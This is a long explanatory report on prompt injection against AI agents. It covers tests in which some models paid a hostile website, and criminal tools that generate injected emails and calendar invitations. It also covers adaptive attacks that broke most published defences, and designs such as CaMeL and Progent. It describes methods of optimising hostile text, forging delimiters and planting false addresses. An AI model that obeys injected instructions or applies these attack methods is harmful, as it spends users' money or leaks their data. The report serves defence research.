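Zscaler built a test agent with a browser and a payment tool, gave it the general task of helping developers, and ran it in an isolated environment with 26 different models. Four made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. That is 15% of the models tested, but it is a poor estimate of the share of agents in use that would pay, because companies use some of these models more than others. The test does show that the text on a live site could make an agent spend money if the agent were able to make payments.

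It is unclear whether this ever happened outside the test. The attackers' wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site demanded. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says, in a summary marked as AI-generated, that the campaigns caused financial losses, but the evidence from the wallet doesn't support that claim. An alert from the security company Rescana lists in its references a LinkedIn post whose title refers to agents tricked into wiring $175,000 in cryptocurrency, but the title alone doesn't confirm that this happened.

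Criminals also sell injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions, from about $150 a month, to programs that generate hostile emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. The invitations are the most worrying because a calendar may add them automatically, so an agent asked to summarise the week can read the attacker's text before the user accepts anything. An antivirus scan of a sample PDF found nothing because the file contained no malware, only a sentence telling the agent to send out all the spreadsheets. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the sentence where the seller had put it, and calls the methods experimental.

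Proofpoint says most reports of prompt injection still come from research and speculation. It suggests that criminals have had little reason to change methods while deceiving people works so well. But it cites one earlier case, reported by Unit 42, of a scam page with text meant to make an automated reviewer approve its advertising.

Interest is still growing. The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026), mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67%. The figure combines three topics, so injection's share of the rise could be small. Bitsight also found a seller offering a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys to AI services, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks.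 Such a tool gives thieves a reason to want the kind of key requested in one of Forcepoint's payloads.

### Six thousand emails and no leak

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment that gives some evidence on the other side. Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his assistant and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. The assistant used the agent software OpenClaw and the model Claude Opus 4.6, and his defence was a few lines in the prompt forbidding it to reveal secrets or run commands because of an email. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some in several languages and some posing as administrators or incident responders, but none of them obtained the secret.

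If each of the 6,000 emails had independently had the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of no leak would be (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.05%, so a higher success rate would be hard to reconcile with the result. But the attempts were not independent. After about 500 emails, the assistant saved a note to memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Obvious attacks at the start of a batch also made it more likely to treat later messages as attacks, until Irarrázaval changed the setup to process each email separately. He expects smaller or less capable models would have done worse, since Anthropic had trained this one to resist injection.

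The secret did not leak, but processing the emails cost more than $500, and Google suspended the assistant's mail account for three days because the traffic looked fraudulent.

The setup also deprived attackers of feedback. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply to emails, although it could, so most senders could not tell how close they had come. Salt Labs researchers could see what Manus did with each email and adjust the next one, which is how they got from an email that Manus stopped to one that ran code.

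## Twelve prompt-injection defences under attacks designed for them

Irarrázaval's assistant kept its secret with a few lines of warning in the prompt and a model that Anthropic had trained to resist injection. Developers have more elaborate versions of both measures, and many add a program that screens incoming text. All these defences try to stop the model from obeying injected text. If they fail, the model can still use every tool it has. Designs such as CaMeL address that problem.

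Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published prompt-injection defences with attacks designed for each one. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It exceeded 90% for most of the twelve, whereas many developers had reported rates close to zero in published tests.

### Marking untrusted content

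Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, found that merely telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore instructions in a document barely changed how often it followed them. They proposed spotlighting, which alters the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and explains the alteration in the system prompt.

The Microsoft team tried three versions. Delimiting puts a marker at each end of the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, so a supplier's message would reach Dana's assistant as "The^delivery^has^moved^to^Friday". Encoding converts the whole text into another notation, such as Base64, which capable models can decode without help.

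The team generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, delimiters roughly halved the attack's success rate from about 60%. Datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0.0%. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well.

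Spotlighting assumes that the attacker cannot forge the marking. An attacker who learns which delimiters an application uses can include them in injected text, and partly for this reason Hines and colleagues advised against relying on delimiters. For datamarking, they suggested using a rare character as the marker, after the application removes any instances of it from the input.

It also assumes that the model uses the marking to work out where text came from. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) casts some doubt on this. It reports that spotlighting works mainly by breaking the attacker's words into unusual tokens, which makes the model less likely to read them as an instruction. This effect depends on how a particular model splits a particular language into tokens, and has little to do with whether the model trusts the text.

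### Training the model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's instructions first, the user's second and anything from a tool last. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. For example, a bot that a developer has set up to sell cars should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but ignore an instruction to sell him a car for a dollar.

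The OpenAI team generated training examples for both situations. For compatible instructions, they took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into pieces and placed them at different ranks. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent. They used a second model to produce realistic injections in search results, and rewarded it for confusing the first.

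The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some types it had not been trained on, but it also refused or ignored some harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues assumed for simplicity that every instruction in web pages and other tool results is hostile. That is too strict for an assistant like Dana's, because she might reasonably ask it to follow the returns procedure in a supplier's email.

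Ranking also depends on the application labelling each passage with its true source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a wrong label is dangerous because the model has been trained to give more weight to text with a privileged label. An attacker may therefore gain more by making text look like the developer's than by arguing against the developer's rules.

### Screening text with a classifier

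A classifier is a separate program that labels text safe or unsafe. Developers usually build one by further training a small language model on ordinary prompts and known attacks. If the classifier flags a message, the application withholds it or returns a standard refusal. Classifiers are popular because developers can add them without changing the main model.

Classifiers rely on hostile text looking different from ordinary text. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier by reading like a note to an employee. A stricter classifier also blocks more of the harmless instructions that fill office mail, such as "please confirm the new address by Friday".

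### How the attackers worked

Most researchers test a defence against a fixed list of attacks that worked on an earlier model. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated methods to optimise the hostile text, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates. Research on image recognition had the same weakness a decade ago. Defences published at leading conferences repeatedly failed once somebody adapted simple, known attacks to them.

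An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, applied adaptive attacks to twelve defences of four types:

- Three change the prompt. They are spotlighting, "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO, which adds an automatically optimised passage.
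- Three train the model on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign).
- Four are classifiers (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor).
- Two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the word does not come back. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the untrusted text.

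RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against jailbreaking, so only ten of the twelve are defences against prompt injection.

The attacks all follow the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and another model scored the outcomes from 1 to 10, with at most 800 queries to the target per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per target, and the team updated that model according to its scores. The team used a gradient attack, which calculates which words to change from the target's internal values, only against RPO. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

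The test conditions favoured the attackers. Against the classifiers, for example, the search received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which few outsiders would see. Nasr and colleagues justify this with a long-standing principle of security research, that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design and has plenty of computing power. Their results therefore measure whether someone can break a defence, not how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

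### Results before and after

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, calendars and travel, and some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. The table gives results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the last column, GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's own template.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed | Search on GPT-5 Mini |
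|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

The trained defences did no better. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign to 96%, from a reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Reinforcement learning beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested, and RPO in 98%. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers redirected the model to a different task and got over 80% accuracy on it, about what they would expect from an undefended model. Attacks on Llama 3.3 70B defended by MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the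 defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

Some defences did little even against fixed attacks. Spotlighting and Model Armor let through 28% of the fixed attacks on Gemini, against 30% with no defence. The 1% that Nasr and colleagues quote as the low point for spotlighting comes from pairing it with MetaSecAlign's model, on which the fixed attack already succeeded only 5% of the time. They also describe the spotlighting they tested as adding delimiters, the version its inventors advised against, so the 99% figure is weaker evidence against the datamarking and encoding versions.

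Much of the successful text resembled EchoLeak's email. It often presented the attacker's action as a routine step needed to finish the user's task, or imitated text from the system. A classifier cannot reliably flag such text without flagging many ordinary messages. With PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, the Gemini agent already completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks.

GPT-5 Mini ignored the fixed attack in every configuration, even with no defence, so even a useless defence would have scored perfectly if tested on that model with that attack. The search still succeeded in about half to four-fifths of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe that more attempts would raise the rate, but they did not run them.

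At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. Of the people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

Automated scoring also sometimes misled the attackers. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times. This exploited a general tendency of language models, so the high scores were not evidence about the defence. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

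### Two cheaper tests: AutoDojo and PIArena

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, object that the attacks in the earlier study often needed a person's help, so other researchers cannot easily repeat them. They also say that study's attacker had access to the model's internals, which is true of the gradient attack but not of the search or the human competition.

Their own attacker is weaker because it has no information about which defence the agent uses or what the user will ask, and it receives only the number of times each text succeeded. In each of just six rounds, a language model takes the best attempts so far, suggests why the others failed and writes a new one. The same text must work for several different users' requests, as an attack planted in a hotel review would have to.

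Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time without any defence, so PIGuard still cut its success rate by almost half. Switching from fixed attacks to AutoDojo raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions from text, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, the rate against PIGuard rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%. Defences that restrict the agent's actions, such as CaMeL, generally withstood attacks better.

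Attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request left the action open. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify the action completely, such as changing an address to one the user supplies, from requests that leave the action to outside content, such as "do everything on the to-do list at this address". Against GPT-4o-mini defended by PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. When the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in a document, the attacker's text can pass as one of those instructions.

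In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on a wider range of work, including answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. Their attacker rewrites the hostile text in ten styles. When none works, it makes the text less conspicuous if the defence caught it, or more insistent if the model ignored it. Across 13 sets of tasks, this raised the average success rate against PISanitizer, another tool that cleans suspicious text, from 4% with a fixed attack to 86%. The rate rose from 25% to 92% against PromptGuard and from 22% to 79% against PIGuard.

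Two defences resisted attack better in PIArena but scored lower on ordinary work, where the undefended model averaged 74%. The adaptive attack succeeded 21% of the time against SecAlign++, a trained model, which averaged 58% on ordinary work. It succeeded 1% of the time against Attention Tracker, a detector, which scored 15% on ordinary work because it rejected most of its input. PIGuard scored 72% on ordinary work in PIArena, though it had nearly halved the number of tasks completed in AgentDojo. The results probably differ because an agent's messages and calendar entries contain more instructions than an encyclopaedia passage does, so a classifier that suits one application may severely impair another.

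Geng and colleagues also tested a case in which the attacker's task is the same kind as the user's. The user asks a factual question, and the attacker plants a false answer in the documents. The planted text need not contain an instruction. The attack succeeded 81% of the time both with no defence and with PIGuard. Detecting it would require knowing which facts are true, and a planted note such as Dana's false bank account is hard to detect for much the same reason.

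### The rates that developers report

Companies now publish injection tests for their own models in "system cards", the reports they release alongside a model. A rate in one of these means little without the number of attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker a meaningful risk. Suppose that 1% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and that an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

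1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. If the 1% already meant the share of targets that fell within 100 attempts, the risk would be 1%.

The table lists published rates with their attempt counts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those in the last four rows come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's comparison of its own models with others.

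| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same test with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, without / with safeguards | 1 | 7.03% / 2.09% | VentureBeat |
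| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Meta's Muse Spark, newer Gray Swan test | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |

Real attempts are not independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some targets are evidently much harder than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones keep failing, so the formula that assumes independence overestimates the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure tends to make the formula underestimate it instead.

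The rates also vary with the model's task. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, but when it operated a computer through its screen, at least one attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts. The later Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well in coding, probably because it was tested differently, with an adaptive attacker built by the security company Gray Swan.

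Newer models have improved on comparable tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, released in July 2026, across 129 browser scenarios. If those were independent trials, the true success rate could still be up to about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the newer model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test included. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

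An attack designed for a specific product can also succeed even when the developer's testing recorded no successful attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a setting in which its coding agent runs commands without asking the user. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. Rehberger later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

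### What the defences cost an attacker

A defence that eventually fails may still be worth having if it makes the attack slower, more expensive or easier to notice. Nasr and colleagues accept this for classifiers, which they call limited but useful because they block unsophisticated attacks. Most of the payloads that Forcepoint found on live websites were unsophisticated.

The defences vary widely in how much they slow a determined attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting raised the median number of queries before the first success only from 13 to 14, while PIGuard raised it to 46 and prevented any success in 29% of scenarios. In the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one task from 11.1% to 0.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro had extra time to reason, raising the average number of tries needed for a success from about nine to about 250. On PromptGuard's task, the success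 rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with the defence (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), presumably because of differences in who took part and how hard they tried.

An attacker who can buy the same product as the victim can easily have a program test hundreds of queries on his own account, where failures have almost no consequences, and then send the victim only the version that worked. This avoids the attention that hundreds of emails to one person would attract.

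## CaMeL: limiting what an injected instruction can do

An attacker who can test hundreds of texts will probably find one that the model follows. Developers can assume that this will happen and limit the consequences. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues for this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 in which he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix a classic confused deputy, such as the compiler that overwrote the billing file, but David C argues that nobody can fix a model in the same way. He wants developers to concentrate on ordinary code that restricts what the application can do, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

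He lists CaMeL among the first major publications on defending applications in this way. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, presented it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL uses two language models and assumes that hostile text can fool the one that reads it, so it relies on the software around them for protection.

### How CaMeL handles a request

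The two models come from a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two can cooperate without the attacker's text reaching the privileged model. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a message, the application stores it under a name such as "address". The privileged model can use that name in a later instruction, but only ordinary software replaces the name with the actual address.

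CaMeL begins by giving the user's request to the privileged model, which writes a short program to carry it out. The application has not yet opened any mail, file or web page, so an attacker's text cannot influence which tools the program calls or in what order. An ordinary agent, by contrast, chooses each tool call after reading the result of the previous one.

An interpreter then runs the program line by line. When a line requires understanding text, such as finding a date in an email, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and receives a value in a fixed format. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and the people who may read it. These tags are called capabilities. They follow the data, so a summary that draws on a stranger's email and an internal spreadsheet carries the origins of both.

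The interpreter checks each tool call against a security policy before running it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, a policy is a Python function that inspects the tool and the arguments the program is about to pass to it, then returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. No language model takes part in this decision.

### A hostile address in the meeting notes

Suppose Dana tells her assistant, "Send the report to the address in the meeting notes." A supplier can edit the notes, and somebody has planted a hostile address there. From Dana's sentence alone, the privileged model might write this program:

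```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
address = quarantined_model("Which address should get the report?", notes)
report  = find_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

In the first case, the planted text is an instruction to forward last month's contracts. Only the quarantined model reads it, and even if that model follows the instruction, it can only return a value for "address". No line of the program opens the contracts, so they aren't forwarded. This attack worked against Dana's original assistant, but CaMeL stops it before any policy applies.

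Now suppose the attacker has simply replaced the genuine address with his own. The quarantined model finds it and returns it, which is exactly what the program asked for. The interpreter runs every line as planned, and the report goes to the attacker unless a policy prevents it. Whether the policy also lets Dana do her work depends on the rule somebody wrote for sending mail:

| Rule for sending mail | Genuine supplier address | Planted address |
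|---|---|---|
| No rule | Allowed | Allowed |
| The recipient must appear in the user's own request | Denied | Denied |
| The recipient must work for Dana's company | Denied | Denied, if it is an outside address |
| The recipient must already have permission to read the report | Allowed, if Dana has shared the report with the supplier | Denied |
| The user must approve any recipient taken from untrusted content | Allowed after Dana approves | Allowed if Dana approves |

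The fourth rule gives the best result because it relies on a record, kept outside the notes, of who may read the report. But that record must be correct. If the company marks every report as readable by anyone, the rule lets the attacker's address through.

Independent tests show that CaMeL's security and its ability to complete tasks both depend heavily on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which compares CaMeL with other systems, tested it with policy checking off and on. With checking off and the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With checking on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

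The same tests exposed a way around the separation of the two models. In one, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so the contents of the file determined which tool ran. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions, as he could with an ordinary agent, and only the policy check could still block them.

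### How AgentDojo measures attacks and useful work

CaMeL's published results come from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used against the twelve defences. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four environments with invented data for office work, the workplace chat service Slack, travel booking and banking. Within each environment, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal. In the travel environment, for instance, the user may want the cheapest top-rated hotel in London while planted text tells the agent to book the most expensive one in Paris.

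The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gave 629 pairs: 40 × 6 in the office environment, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs by June 2026.

The benchmark reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without any hostile side effect. Attack success rate is the share of all pairs in which the attack succeeds. A short piece of code determines each outcome by examining the simulated environment afterwards, for example by checking whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because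 an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

The 2024 models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. The attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best of them. More capable models were generally easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### CaMeL's results and its costs

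With OpenAI's model o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, a drop of about one-twelfth. These figures come from a survey of similar systems in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

AgentDojo counted two attacks against CaMeL as successful, and *The LLMbda Calculus* explains both. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document that the attacker controlled. CaMeL's designers exclude this case because the user had let the document determine the payment, but it resembles the planted address and could cost a real user money. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's check wrongly counted the quoted text as a successful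 attack.

CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, so a task that cost ten cents would cost about 28 cents with CaMeL. Running the interpreter and the policy functions adds almost nothing to that cost.

The share of tasks CaMeL completes also depends on good tool documentation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the system needed an exact description of each tool's output format. An ordinary agent can call a calendar tool, see how the dates are formatted and adapt, but CaMeL's privileged model must write its date-handling code before any tool has run. The original CaMeL evaluation used expanded tool descriptions for the same reason. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* presents documenting the formats as a modest, one-time task for developers for each set of tools. That seems fair for a company's own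 tools, but less so if users can connect new ones at any time.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted content cannot add a step to a program already written, and that a tool call will not run if the policy denies it. These guarantees hold however persuasive the hostile text is, provided that the software and tags are correct and the request is the user's own.

CaMeL is not designed to keep false statements out of answers. If a hostile email contains the false claim that the Rotterdam delivery has moved to Friday, the quarantined model may repeat it in Dana's summary. No tool call breaks a rule, but if Dana then reschedules a lorry, she herself does what the attacker wanted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that an attacker can influence a reply the quarantined model drafts. The reply might mislead a colleague or contain instructions for the colleague's own assistant.

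A program can also leak secrets through its behavior, without sending them anywhere. If a program opens an outside web page once for every unpaid invoice, the page's owner can count the visits and learn the number of invoices, although no request contains that number. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated a leak of this kind and another in which the attacker triggers an error that occurs only for some values of the private data, so that an observer learns something from whether the program continued. The designers also discussed leaks through timing, which their implementation reduces.

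Every protected application also needs somebody to write its policies and decide which sources to trust. CaMeL and similar systems usually treat what the user types as trusted, but the user may have pasted it from a hostile web page. In FIDES, another system that tracks the origin of data, a source counts as trusted if the developer forgets to label it, so one omission can leave the application vulnerable without anybody noticing. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policy functions check one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole run, such as a rule that a ledger entry must eventually follow every payment.

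Requests are hardest to handle when untrusted text has to influence an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and adding a meeting to the calendar if the email proposes one. Refusing to let the email affect the calendar would make the request impossible to fulfill. In such cases, CaMeL usually asks the user.

### Asking the user to approve

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend asking for approval before sensitive actions wherever this is practical, but they warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones. If an assistant interrupts too often, its user learns to click "yes" without reading. The interface also affects how easily people can review an action. Dana can review a draft fairly easily on a large screen, but doing so by voice while driving is much harder.

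Asking the user fewer questions means deciding which actions are safe enough to take without asking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a message to a coworker, which cannot send data outside the company, could contain a request to approve a dangerous change or ignore an alert. Careful users can also miss attacks they can't see, such as private data hidden in a message as characters that the screen doesn't display.

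Dana also has little basis for judging the planted address, because she did not know the address when she told the assistant to look in the notes. The question would be more useful if it showed that the address came from a shared document and that an outsider had changed the document yesterday. CaMeL's tags could supply the first of these facts, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking data in this way may lead to better approval requests.

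### Six design patterns

CaMeL uses one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six patterns follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile content can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, though a hostile request could choose a listed action |
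| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any results | Change the arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model uses tools, and a quarantined one reads untrusted text | Falsify the values that the quarantined model returns |
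| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before the application reads untrusted data, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's text from the prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier step that used the text |

Restricting the choice of tools achieves little if the permitted tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file-organising assistant that commits in advance to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection cannot make it use any other command, but may still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

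Stricter designs block more attacks but also prevent more useful work. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a bare list of functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. An injected instruction is unlikely to get through, but the conversion also removes explanations and examples that a programmer would want. The researchers conclude that developers cannot yet secure an agent meant for arbitrary tasks, and should build agents for particular purposes and combine several design patterns.

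### The privilege rule

David C recommends a simpler rule, which he credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company would not let a random correspondent use its internal tools, so a model reading an email from that correspondent should not be able to use them either.

Narisetty and colleagues trace much the same idea to Biba's 1977 work on computer security. In one version of Biba's model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer alter anything at a higher level.

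Applying the rule strictly to Dana's assistant would block her reply to the supplier about pallets as well as the theft of the contracts. CaMeL avoids part of this loss by splitting the work between two models. The quarantined model reads the supplier's email and has almost no privileges, while the privileged model never reads the email and can keep Dana's privileges. The policy can then be based on where each value came from, so the whole assistant doesn't have to be treated as if it were the supplier.

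### Progent: rules that tighten during a task

Adopting CaMeL means rebuilding an agent around a new interpreter, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and checks every call it makes to a tool. Rules allow or forbid each call according to the tool's name and arguments. For example, a rule can allow messages only to a user called Alice. Ordinary code enforces the rules, applying prohibitions first and blocking any call that no rule allows.

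A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since this model may read hostile text, Progent compares the old and new rules before applying a change. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ narrows the old one if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if P′ allows nothing that P did not. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions mechanically, checks this condition. Progent applies a narrower policy automatically and treats any other change as an expansion that needs approval. Without approval, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but never grow.

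This guarantee does not protect Dana from the planted address. Her request does not contain the recipient, so the first policy might allow her assistant to send mail to anyone. After the assistant reads the notes, the model could propose restricting mail to the address it found there. Because this change narrows the policy, Progent would apply it without asking, and the attacker's address would become the only one allowed. Progent's rules contain argument values but no record of where they came from.

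On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks from AgentDojo's travel environment because they only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, which Progent does not claim to prevent.

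In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a user who always says yes. The low rates are therefore a result of the model usually writing good rules, not of the guarantee, which applies only between approvals. Even without updates to the initial rules, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%.

When a person reviewed every expansion, the rate fell to zero. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a change that added a malicious address, so the result is weak evidence of what ordinary users would do. More encouragingly, only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a user would face few questions.

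### The adaptive test of Progent

Most of these results come from attacks that predate the defence. Several of the twelve retested defences also earned their good reputations against such attacks. Shi and colleagues did try three attacks designed for Progent, aimed at the model that updates the rules, and found that they raised the success rate only slightly. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues, of the security company LaunchSafe, published an independent test. It has not been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe builds its own products on the same approach.

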